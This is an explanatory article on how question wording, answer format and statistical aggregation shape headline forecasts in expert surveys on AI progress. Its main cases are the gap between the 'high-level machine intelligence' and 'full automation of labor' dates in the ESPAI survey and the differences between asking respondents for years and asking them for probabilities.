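# How Question Wording and Aggregation Shape the Headline Forecast in Expert Surveys on AI

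## How a survey turns thousands of answers into one forecast

Researchers have surveyed AI experts since at least 2009 about when machines will match people at their work and what will happen if they do. One of the largest of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two dates from the 2023 round for what sounds like nearly the same event. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave a 50% chance by 2116 of "full automation of labor" (FAOL), meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

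Analysts computed both dates from thousands of replies, so neither is any one person's answer. The survey's designers and the analysts made a series of choices from questionnaire to abstract, most of which could reasonably have been different.

### Who answered, and what they saw

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues. Five are conferences, where most machine learning research appears (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI), and the sixth is the journal JMLR. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. In October 2023, 2,778 people answered at least one question. The 2022 round was much smaller, with 738 respondents from a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML alone. AI Impacts was still describing the 2024 results as "coming soon" at the end of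 October 2025, so the arguments over method mostly concern the 2023 data.

Almost no one saw more than a fraction of the questionnaire. To keep it short (the team estimated a median of 16 minutes), the survey software gave each person a randomly chosen set of questions, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the all-tasks date is based on 1,714 responses and the all-jobs date on 774, from two separate groups of people.

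Because chance alone decides who sees which version of a question, the two groups should hold roughly the same views on average. If their answers differ by more than luck would explain, the difference must come from something in the questions. In effect, the survey contains a set of small experiments on its own wording, which is why so much of the evidence about wording comes from this one project.

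Respondents were also randomly assigned one of two formats for the timing questions, which they kept throughout the survey. Half got fixed-probabilities questions, in which they estimated how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half got fixed-years questions, in which they estimated the probability of the event happening within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI, the last interval was 40 years because of a mistake in an earlier round, which the team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.) In both formats, everyone who answered in full gave three pairs, each made up of a year and a probability.

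Questions about catastrophe worked differently. There the team asked for probabilities directly, and most versions gave no deadline at all.

### Who did not answer

Fifteen percent of the people AI Impacts could reach took part, and if the other 85% think differently, the results suffer from non-response bias, which no change of wording or arithmetic can remove. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that this bias is probably small. The response rate is ordinary. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but suggested about 10% for invitation lists above 20,000, and a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a rate of 4%. Few people quit partway or skipped questions (item non-response). Of those who started, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The larger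 concern is therefore people who never started (unit non-response). To keep worry about AI risk from deciding who opened the invitation, the team offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment as everybody else, which makes the risk figure hard to attribute to worried activists. This is weaker evidence about the forecast dates, and uninterested people who take a survey may still differ from those who ignore it. Industry researchers were also underrepresented, which could matter. Grace and colleagues checked public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and found people in industry only 61% as common among the respondents. Grace lists non-response among the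 survey's real limitations and suggests that paying some people much more than $50 would help to measure it.

### Other surveys of the same kind

Several other surveys serve as points of comparison. Müller and Bostrom ran an early expert survey in 2012 and 2013. In 2019, 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors took part in a survey by Zhang and colleagues. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked subject experts and superforecasters (people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate) about the risk of human extinction. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), begun in 2025, repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a 2026 wave.

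### One person's curve

Suppose a survey team asks when a robot will be able to cook dinner in a kitchen it has never seen before, and a researcher named Ana gives a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2060.

Ana's three answers are points on a chart with years along the bottom and probability up the side. A smooth line through them is a cumulative curve, which gives for each year the probability that the event has happened by then. If *T* is the year the robot first manages it, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), and Ana has reported F(2030) = 0.1, F(2040) = 0.5 and F(2060) = 0.9. A cumulative curve can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Grace and colleagues threw out 555 of 17,793 survey answers in which the probability went down as the years went on. They kept answers of "never", entering them as 100 million years.

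Ana's curve passes 50% at 2040. The thirty years between Ana's 10% date and 90% date are a measure of Ana's own uncertainty.

### Five people's answers

In this example, four of Ana's colleagues also answer the survey. From lowest to highest, the five probabilities for 2040 are 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% (Ana's) and 90%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, which here is 20%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which here is 35%. They differ because the mean depends on how extreme each answer is, while the median depends only on whether each answer falls above or below the middle. If the most confident colleague lowered their answer from 90% to 60%, the mean would drop to 29% and the median would stay at 20%.

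A percentile extends the idea of the median to other places in the line. The 25th percentile is the answer with a quarter of the others below it, the median is the 50th percentile, and the 75th percentile has three quarters of the others below it. With five people, these are the second, third and fourth answers, which here are 10%, 20% and 50%. The middle half of this group therefore runs from 10% to 50%.

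"Median" has a second, confusing use in this field. It can also mean the year at which a single cumulative curve passes 50%, which is different from the middle answer among respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the ESPAI result as "a median estimate of a 50 percent probability" of HLMI by 2047. Most readers would take this to mean that 2047 was the middle answer when the researchers' answers were put in order. Grace and colleagues actually averaged everyone's curves and took the year at which the average passed 50%.

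### Being unsure and disagreeing

If all ten experts on a panel give the robot cook a 50% chance by 2040, the mean is 50%. The mean is also 50% if five of them are certain it will have happened by then and five are certain it will not. The mean alone therefore doesn't show whether the experts are all equally unsure or are certain of opposite outcomes, in which case half of them are wrong.

A gentle slope in the pooled curve may come from experts who are each unsure or from confident experts who disagree with each other, and the curve alone cannot show which. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) therefore recommends adding a shaded band that contains the middle half of the individual curves. The slope of the pooled curve shows the uncertainty in the combined forecast, and the width of the band shows how far apart the experts are. Grace and colleagues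 had instead drawn a few randomly chosen individual curves behind the pooled one, which gives an impression of the spread without measuring it.

Charts of survey results often also carry a confidence interval, which estimates how much the pooled curve might have moved if a different sample of researchers had answered. With enough respondents, the interval becomes narrow even when they disagree strongly, though readers can easily mistake a narrow interval for agreement. The interval around the HLMI curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, and Grace and colleagues warn in the caption that this reflects the larger sample rather than any convergence in respondents' predictions.

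### What counts as a framing effect

In work on these surveys, a framing effect is any difference in answers that comes from how a question is asked rather than what it is about. Psychologists often use the term more narrowly. Grace and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper for it. In that paper's best-known experiment, about a disease expected to kill 600 people, most participants favored a program when told it would save 200 people, but most rejected the same program when told 400 people would die. The two descriptions are logically equivalent and differ only in whether they emphasize gains or losses.

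ESPAI's two answer formats come close to that strict standard, because both ask for points on what should be the same curve for a person with settled beliefs. The two questions about tasks and jobs fit the standard less clearly. Grace and colleagues say that the difference between them would seem to be a framing effect "insofar as HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event", but add that respondents may not see the two as so closely connected. The broad sense of framing also includes influences unrelated to gains and losses, such as the questions a person has just answered or the examples printed beside the answer box.

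Thorough testing does not solve the problem. AI Impacts had trial respondents think aloud as they answered new questions, which is a good way to catch wording that people misunderstand. It helps much less when two wordings are both clear but people still give different numbers in response to them.

### From questionnaire to headline

For a forecast of timing, the work goes in this order:

1. The survey team words the question. This includes defining the event and deciding what respondents read or answer just before it.
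2. The team picks an answer format, asking either for a year or for a probability.
3. Analysts fit a curve to each person's three points, which fills in all the years and probabilities that the person never mentioned.
4. They pool the individual curves into one. ESPAI's published dates come from the mean curve, which averages everyone's probability at each year.
5. They choose a statistic to report. Usually this is the year at which the pooled curve reaches 50%, although the 10% year or a range of years is just as easy to read off.
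6. Somebody describes the statistic in words, first in the paper's abstract and later in news stories and policy documents, where there may be room for only one number and half a sentence of explanation.

ESPAI's design makes step 3 hard to avoid. Half the respondents gave years and half gave probabilities, and a year can't be averaged with a probability. Turning each person's answers into a curve allows both halves to go into the same calculation.

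For the extinction questions, each respondent gives a single probability with no series of dates, so analysts have no curves to fit or pool. They summarize the raw percentages directly, and the result depends more on whether they report the median, the mean or the share of people above some threshold.

Wording and format are fixed once the invitations go out, and a team can measure how much they mattered only if it randomized the versions. Anyone with the data can redo the later steps, and Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized answers online. Adamczewski, who describes the fitting and pooling as requiring "a number of judgement calls", reran the 2023 analysis with different choices and released the code, which AI Impacts plans to use for future rounds.

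## All tasks or all jobs: two wordings, about seventy years apart

The largest gap in ESPAI's timing results comes from the wording of the question. Some researchers forecast when machines will be able to do every task, and others when machines will be able to do every job. In every published round, the pooled date for jobs has been later by roughly seventy years or more.

### What each group read

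The HLMI definition applies directly to every task. The FAOL definition starts with a single occupation, which becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor arrives when every occupation has reached that point. Both groups were told to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. They were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as soon as machines could do it, even if every employer still prefers people.

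A job looks like a bundle of tasks. A pharmacist, for example, checks prescriptions, counts out pills, warns customers about side effects and orders stock. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and the same is true of any other job. HLMI therefore seems to guarantee FAOL. The survey's wording encourages this reading, since the last sentence of the FAOL definition refers to a whole occupation as "the task".

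This puts a limit on what consistent answers can look like. If HLMI guarantees FAOL, then for any year *t*,

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

The cumulative curve for jobs should never lie below the curve for tasks, so its 50% date should be the same or earlier. On a strict reading, FAOL might even come slightly earlier, because it requires only that someone could build the machines. In the survey, however, the curve for jobs lies below the curve for tasks and reaches 50% later.

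HLMI was originally defined in terms of jobs. In Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, which appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), it meant a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues explain that they started from this definition and made it more demanding. Their version requires machines to do all tasks instead of most professions, and to do them more cheaply as well as better. They call the FAOL question "logically similar" and list it among three ways of getting at HLMI forecasts.

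### The dates in each round

Grace and colleagues give these pooled dates for the three published rounds. The gaps are simple subtractions.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap at 50% | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
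| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

Some of these numbers appear elsewhere with slightly different values. The 2016 date for FAOL is sometimes given as 2136, probably because the 2017 paper gives the wait as 122 years in its text and rounds it to 120 in its abstract. The 2022 date for HLMI was 2059 when AI Impacts first published it, but small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it by a year. The 2016 counts include answers that the team would have removed in later rounds.

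The 2023 dates appear to be the latest available. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey.

The two groups disagreed even about the near future, although their 10% dates for 2023 are only ten years apart. Adamczewski published the raw answers, without any curve fitting or pooling, and the two groups' median answers differ widely from the start.

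| Median answer, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The pooled 10% date for FAOL is early because the mean curve averages probabilities, so a minority who expect FAOL soon can raise the average to 10% while most respondents are still near zero. The median answer for HLMI's 50% point was 20 years, but only about 15% of the respondents who gave dates for FAOL put its 50% point within that time.

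### Differences that explain little

Besides their definitions, the two sets of questions differed in their time horizons, their sample sizes, an assumption about science and the questions that came just before them. Three of these four differences can't account for much of the gap.

The time horizons are the easiest to rule out. In the fixed-years format, the longest horizon was 50 years for FAOL and 40 for HLMI, and a more distant year might make the event itself seem more distant. But respondents in the fixed-probabilities format saw no years at all, and their median 50% dates were still 50 years apart. In the fixed-years format, respondents also gave FAOL a much lower chance within 50 years than HLMI within 40.

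A smaller sample adds noise to a result but does not make it systematically later. The FAOL date is noisier than the HLMI date. When Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with people who had published only at the other venues, the two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months and their FAOL dates by about six years. But six years is small compared with the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap that has gone in the same direction three times.

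The assumption about science needs a little arithmetic. Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who fears a war or a collapse that would stop research could reasonably give FAOL a later date. Let *d* be the chance of such a disruption before year *t*. Then

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ (1 − *d*) × P(FAOL by *t*, given no disruption).

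If the groups would otherwise have given the same answers, the last term is the HLMI answer. For 20 years ahead, the average answers were 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, so 1 − *d* can be at most about 0.35. Researchers would then have to put *d*, the chance of a disaster for science within 20 years, at 65% or more. This is only a rough check because it treats each group as one person, but it suggests that the assumption could explain a small part of the gap, not most of it.

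### What came just before the FAOL question

The HLMI group gave their forecast right after reading the definition. The FAOL group first forecast when four particular jobs would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to be fully automatable, and forecast when that would happen. The survey asked them about all jobs only after these questions.

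Asking respondents about the last job before asking about all jobs could greatly affect their FAOL answers. All jobs are automatable once the last one is, so a person who has just written "80 years" for judges can hardly write "25 years" for all jobs. The FAOL answer becomes close to a repeat of the previous one. The survey did not ask the HLMI group to name the hardest task they could think of.

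There is some evidence that the two answers shift together. Among people who gave dates in the fixed-probabilities format, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for the last job was about 32 years sooner in 2023 than in 2022, and the FAOL date was about 38 years sooner. The HLMI date was about 12 years sooner, and the date for truck drivers hardly changed. However, the uncertainty ranges on the two large shifts are very wide, and the dates would also shift together if people were just being consistent. A better check would be how often individual respondents gave the same date for FAOL as for the job they named as last, which the public data should allow.

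An order effect of this kind could come purely from the numbers, if people who have just typed a large number stay near it in their next answer. It could also come from the reasons people think of while answering, which would lead to different predictions.

### Naming the hard parts

Under Tversky and Koehler's 1994 support theory, an event seems more likely when its description lists the different ways it can happen. For example, people judge "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" to be more likely than "death from natural causes". Ten years later, Kruger and Evans found that people expected a chore to take longer if they first listed its steps.

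FAOL has not arrived if machines can't yet replace surgeons, or AI researchers, or whichever workers the respondent thinks will be last. According to the theory, listing these possibilities makes failure seem more likely in any given year and so pushes the forecast date back. "Every task" involves the same obstacles, but without a prompt people may judge it by the tasks that come to mind easily and give too little weight to the word "every". Suppose there are ten independent obstacles, each with a 90% chance of being overcome by 2050. Someone picturing a typical obstacle would answer 90%, but the chance of overcoming all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real obstacles in AI are probably not independent, since one advance may overcome several, so the true drop would be smaller.

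ESPAI has some odd results that fit this account. Each respondent also forecast four narrow tasks from a list of 39, which included solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date for this at 27 years, three years later than the date for all tasks. Both questions concern tasks, so the difference between tasks and jobs can't explain the gap. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a machine could be better than every human mathematician and still need years to solve the problem, and because three years is a small difference between two separate groups of respondents. Still, the forecast for one specific hard task was at least as distant as the forecast for all tasks, which the question didn't list.

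The list also included truck driver and retail salesperson, two jobs that people expected machines to manage fairly soon. In 2023, truck driver was among the tasks that the pooled forecast put about 12 years away. If people simply stay close to the numbers they have just given, these two answers should have pulled the FAOL date earlier. The vividness explanation therefore works only if the hard examples count for more than the easy ones. That is plausible when the question is about *all* jobs, but no one has tested it in this survey.

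### The small sound of "task"

Respondents may read "task" as something short and well defined, like summarizing a document or folding a shirt, and "occupation" as something that requires years of experience, responsibility for results, and knowing what to do without instructions. If so, the gap should appear even when the survey asks about a single job, with no list of jobs and no question about the last one to be automated.

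In the 2023 ranking by date, surgeon and AI researcher both come after HLMI, so the pooled forecasts imply that machines will do every task better than people before they can do the work of an AI researcher. The first round had the same inversion. Grace and colleagues reported an overall wait of 45 years for HLMI, while the wait for the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years depending on where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Among those who had studied in Asia, the wait for AI researcher (109 years) was even longer than the wait for all jobs (104 years), which is inconsistent because "all jobs" includes AI researcher. Only 97 people answered about FAOL in that round, so the regional figures are shaky.

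A narrow task from the 2023 survey gives a closer comparison. Respondents estimated when AI could take a one-sentence research question, carry out a machine learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference, with no further human help. The pooled answer was 19 years. This task seems to cover much of what an AI researcher does, yet the forecast for the *occupation* of AI researcher was later than the 24 years for HLMI. Part of the difference is justified, because researchers also choose questions and supervise students, and "better and more cheaply than human workers" is a higher standard than one acceptable paper.

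Even so, these results don't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the example. "AI researcher" is an occupation, but it is also a vivid, difficult example from a profession whose difficulties the respondents know unusually well. Respondents gave truck driving, also an occupation, a near date, so calling something a job is not enough to push its forecast into the next century.

### Reading FAOL as a different event

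Respondents may also have pictured different events. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues mention two possibilities that came up during question testing. People might think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or they might include the time employers take to adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

The evidence for the physical-work idea is weak. When Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs that respondents thought likely to be among the last to be automated, the largest category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). Most of this work is not manual. Respondents had just seen AI researcher as an example, which may have steered some of them toward computing. But they also gave fairly near dates for physical work when asked about it directly.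 The pooled forecast for wiring a new house was 17 years, seven years sooner than HLMI.

Adoption is a more plausible explanation, because even careful readers mistakenly include it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", a reading the survey's instruction excluded. If professional analysts can read it that way, so can a researcher halfway through a 16-minute questionnaire. But adoption should also delay the automation of truck driving, because fleets must be replaced and regulators satisfied, and respondents expected that fairly soon. Adoption could explain most of a 69-year gap only if it were much slower in the remaining jobs.

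### Is it a framing effect?

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". Whether to call the gap a framing effect is a separate dispute that affects how anyone should use the two dates.

Adamczewski argues that the questions are two framings of one question and should in principle get the same forecast, and therefore merges the answers into a single estimate. The near-identical definitions, the designers' original purpose and the direction of the gap all support this view. A literal difference in meaning could make FAOL arrive earlier than HLMI, but it can't easily make it arrive decades later. The events of 2022 and 2023 also affected the two forecasts similarly, shortening the wait for each milestone by about a third (from 37 to 24 years for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL). Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the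 FAOL date moved 26 years later, although the early FAOL samples were small.

The preprint calls the link between tasks and jobs "debatable", so the two wordings may differ in meaning. A restaurant manager orders food, writes the schedule and deals with complaints, but also notices that a cook is unwell and decides that this matters more than the order. A machine could beat people at each item on a written list of duties and still be bad at running the restaurant. On a strict reading, deciding what to do next is also a task, so "every task" already includes it, but many respondents may not understand the question that way. They could then sincerely give two different dates, one for machines that are better at any assignment they are given and the other for machines that can take over a whole role.

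Much of the disagreement is about whether the printed definition or the respondent's understanding determines what a question is about. If the definition does, then people who add adoption or leave out judgment have been swayed by presentation, and the gap is a framing effect. On this view, neither date shows a settled opinion, so there is no good reason to quote 2047 without 2116. Adamczewski notes that a purist might even call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". If the respondent's understanding determines the subject, the same people have answered a different question, and someone using the forecasts should find out which event matters for the decision at hand and use that date.

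The present evidence suggests that framing explains at least a large part of the gap. The definitions imply the opposite order, and respondents gave a named hard task a later date than "every task" even without any mention of jobs. The HLMI date may need as much explanation as the FAOL date, since it is earlier than the dates for several things it should include. Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they entered it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the HLMI forecast. But Grace and colleagues caution that progress in separate research areas has no clear relationship to when machines can do everything.

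### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing comparison changes several things at once. A better experiment would change them one at a time, with every respondent getting the same horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years. Three changes, each either present or absent, give eight versions of the questionnaire:

| What varies | Explanation it tests | What to expect if the explanation is right |
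|---|---|---|
| "Every task" or "every occupation" | "Task" sounds small, or people see two events | Later dates for occupations even with no examples first |
| No lead-in, or four examples and the hardest case | Hard parts become vivid, or earlier answers act as anchors | Later dates after the lead-in, for tasks as well as occupations |
| With or without the assumption that science continues | Fear of disruption | Later dates without the assumption, for both wordings |

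The examples in the task version would need to match the jobs in difficulty, for instance "perform any operation a surgeon performs" for "surgeon". The 2023 round collected 2,488 usable answers to the two questions, so a survey of the same size could give each version to about 310 people, more than the 202 whose answers produced the 2022 survey's date for FAOL.

A few additions to the survey would separate explanations that this table does not distinguish. Some respondents could discuss the hardest case without giving a date for it. If their forecasts moved as far as everyone else's, the change would come from thinking about the reasons, not from having just entered a date. Others could read a sentence explaining that an occupation consists of tasks, including the task of deciding what to do next. If that sentence closed the gap between the wordings, it would mean that people had been picturing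 a different event for each wording.

A last group could answer both questions on one page, with a chance to revise. Respondents who then moved their two dates closer together would be treating the original difference as a mistake. Any who kept the dates fifty years apart could explain why in a sentence or two, which would show whether they were thinking of adoption, physical work, or something about jobs that the survey's designers left out of "every task".

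## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

ESPAI also varied whether people typed a number of years or a percentage, which doesn't change what the question is about. In the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), half the respondents read "How many years until you expect" each probability of HLMI, and the other half read "How likely is it that HLMI exists" after each number of years.

Ana, the researcher in the robot-cook example, named 2030, 2040 and 2060 as the years with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Suppose the software had instead put Ana in the half asked for probabilities and had asked about those same three years. Someone with a settled view would answer 10%, 50% and 90%. If Ana answered 5%, 30% and 60%, the 50% date for the robot cook would move from 2040 to the early 2050s, even though Ana had learned nothing new about robots.

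Nobody in ESPAI answers in both formats, so any comparison must be between groups. Medians make this fairly easy. Suppose the median 50% date among people who name years is 20 years away. Half of them then put that date at 20 years or sooner, so they should each give at least a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years. The group asked for probabilities should therefore also give a median of 50% for 20 years ahead, apart from sampling noise.

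### Twice the wait

Asking for a probability gave later dates for HLMI than asking for a year in 2023, as it had in 2016 and 2022. In the raw 2023 medians from Adamczewski, people who named years put the 50% date 20 years away, while people who named probabilities gave 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The pooled forecasts also differ by a factor of two. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years among people who named years, and after 34 years among people who named probabilities.

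The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the headline HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The gap doesn't cast doubt on that shift, because both surveys used both formats, and even the 34-year figure was slightly shorter than the combined 37 years from 2022. Answers within each group also differed by more than the two medians did. The middle 70% of people who named years put their 50% date between 7 and 50 years away.

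For FAOL, asking for a year implies a probability of roughly 23% at 50 years, while asking for a probability gave a median of only 10%. The 23% comes from a straight line between the median 10% date, 40 years away, and the median 50% date, 70 years away. Comparing the 50% date directly with the 10% probability would exaggerate the difference, because the two answers are about different years.

Adamczewski's own worked example is the job of retail salesperson, which respondents expected machines to manage much sooner. People who gave probabilities had a median of 50% for 2043, so about half of the people who named years should have put their 50% date at 2043 or earlier, but about 85% did. For 2073, the median probability was 90%, yet at least 85% of the people who named years put their 90% date before then. More than a quarter of the people who gave probabilities put 2073 at 100%, but that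 group also had more doubters than the group that named years.

### Later from the start, or only flatter?

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives medians in both formats for HLMI, FAOL and several jobs. In nine cases, one group's median year is also a year for which the survey asked the other group for a probability, so the two formats can be compared directly.

| Event, 2016 survey | Years ahead | Chance implied by people who named years | Median chance from people who gave probabilities |
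|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Job expected to be among the last | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The last column is lower in eight cases and equal in one. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, a short page about this effect, describes the curves from the probability format as "a little flatter". A curve that was only flatter would start above the year-format curve and end below it. But these answers are lower at the start too, where 10% becomes 5% or 3%, so the probability format seems to delay the whole forecast.

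The same page reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, showed the effect when the team tested its questions, but it still calls the evidence "modest". The statistical evidence from 2016 is also modest. When Grace and colleagues analyzed individual HLMI forecasts from that round, adjusting for region, seniority and other characteristics, respondents asked for years gave waits about 29% shorter than those asked for probabilities (p = .044). That difference is barely significant by the usual threshold, and the difference between people who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America was much larger. The main evidence for a real effect is that it appeared in the same direction in three rounds and across many questions.

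### A date that neither group gave

The published date of 2047 combines the two formats. With half the curves from each group, the mean curve is

F(t) = ½ F_years(t) + ½ F_probabilities(t).

The curve for people who named years reaches 50% at 17 years, or 2040 counting from 2023. The curve for people who gave probabilities reaches 50% at 34 years, or 2057. The average of the two is below 50% at 17 years, because the second curve hasn't reached 50% yet, and above 50% at 34 years, because the first is well past it. The average crosses 50% at 24 years, so the combined forecast is 2047, which neither group gave.

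The headline date depends on the mix of question formats, so if AI Impacts dropped the probability format from the next round, the forecast wait for HLMI could fall by about seven years without any researcher changing their mind. The mix also affects comparisons between surveys. Most earlier surveys on HLMI had asked for years, so when AI Impacts compared its 2016 result with theirs, it used the median from the year format alone, 2057, instead of the combined 2061.

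Grace and colleagues averaged the two formats because earlier surveys of AI experts asked for years, psychologists who study forecasting usually ask for probabilities, and the team found no clear guidance on which was more accurate. Adamczewski cites this practice in the argument over tasks and jobs, saying that anyone who refuses to merge those two wordings should, to be consistent, also refuse to merge the answer formats. But averaging is easier to defend for the answer formats, because a year and a probability for HLMI are plainly about the same event, while people may picture different events when they read "task" and "occupation". It would still help to report the separate results, 2040 and 2057, next to the combined 2047.

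### Formats that agree in the middle

In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would exist that has experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. The researchers came from the list of authors that ESPAI had used in 2023. Some respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a system, and the others gave the probability that one would exist by 2024, 2034 and 2100.

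The median answers were 2030, 2050 and 2100 among researchers who named years, and 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100 among those who gave probabilities. To compare the formats at the same dates, the team fitted a curve to each person's answers, excluding the 9% of respondents whose answers no curve fit.

| Median chance, from fitted curves | By 2034 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
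| AI researchers who gave probabilities | 30% | 49% | 71% |
| AI researchers who named years | 12% | 50% | 90% |
| Public who gave probabilities | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Public who named years | 15% | 50% | 97% |

The 50% dates were practically the same in both formats, and a statistical test found no significant difference (p = .882). But the test compared only the middle of the curves. People who gave probabilities thought the event more likely by 2034 and less likely by 2100 than people who gave years did, so their curve was flatter in this survey. A headline 50% date would not have shown this difference, while a headline probability for the next ten years would have been more than twice as high in the probability format.

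Respondents also guessed what others would say. Researchers who guessed a year almost exactly matched their colleagues' actual median of 2050. Those who guessed a probability put their colleagues' median for 2034 at 50%, when it was 25%. Part of the reason may be that 50% is a natural answer when one has no idea.

The questionnaire makes the formats hard to compare. Before forecasting, all respondents picked dates for eight mental capacities from a list of 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and never. Those who later named years had therefore already seen the years given to the other group, which could have made the two groups' forecasts more similar.

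The year format also had no way to answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made its dates too early. In a separate question, a quarter of the researchers gave at least a 50% chance that such a system would never exist. For them, there is no year by which the system has a 90% chance of existing, but the form still called for one. ESPAI accepted "never", but hardly anyone seems to have written it. Each "never" was counted as 100 million years, and the average 90% date for HLMI was about 457,000 years away, so at most one person in 200 can have given that answer.

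### Ranges, odds and starting points

Tversky and Kahneman report almost exactly this comparison in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked one group for low and high estimates of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. The low estimates were supposed to have a 10% chance of being above the true value, and the high estimates a 90% chance. A second group saw the first group's median estimates and gave the odds that each was too high. Consistent answers would have been 9 to 1 one way or the other, but the median was only 3 to 1, or 75%.

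Their explanation was that people start from a convenient number and don't adjust it enough. Someone asked for a high estimate starts from a best guess and stays too close to it, which makes the range too narrow. Someone asked for odds may start from 50–50 and stay too close to that. In 2004, Winman, Hansson and Juslin found a similar pattern. People who had to produce a range for a stated probability were badly overconfident, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when they judged the probability of a range the researchers supplied.

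Juslin and colleagues later suggested that limited memory is the cause. Suppose a researcher thinks of five past breakthroughs and how long each took. The share that took under 20 years is, on average, a reasonable estimate of the probability of a breakthrough within 20 years. But five cases will rarely include both very fast and very slow breakthroughs, so a range based on their spread will usually be too narrow.

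All this fits the subjective-experience survey well. People who named years gave steep curves, and people who gave probabilities stayed closer to 50%, with 71% for 2100 instead of 90%. It fits ESPAI only in part. A pull toward 50–50 could turn the 90% for the surgeon question into 50%, but it should also have raised the 10% answers, which instead fell. It also can't explain why 50% for HLMI became 30%.

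The years printed in a question may work as hints. In a 1985 study by Schwarz and colleagues, 16% of people reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when the answer scale stopped there, compared with 38% when it began there. Apparently people took the scale as a sign of what was normal. ESPAI respondents could similarly take horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years as a sign that the event falls somewhere in that period. For a distant event like FAOL, this should make forecasts earlier, but they were later.

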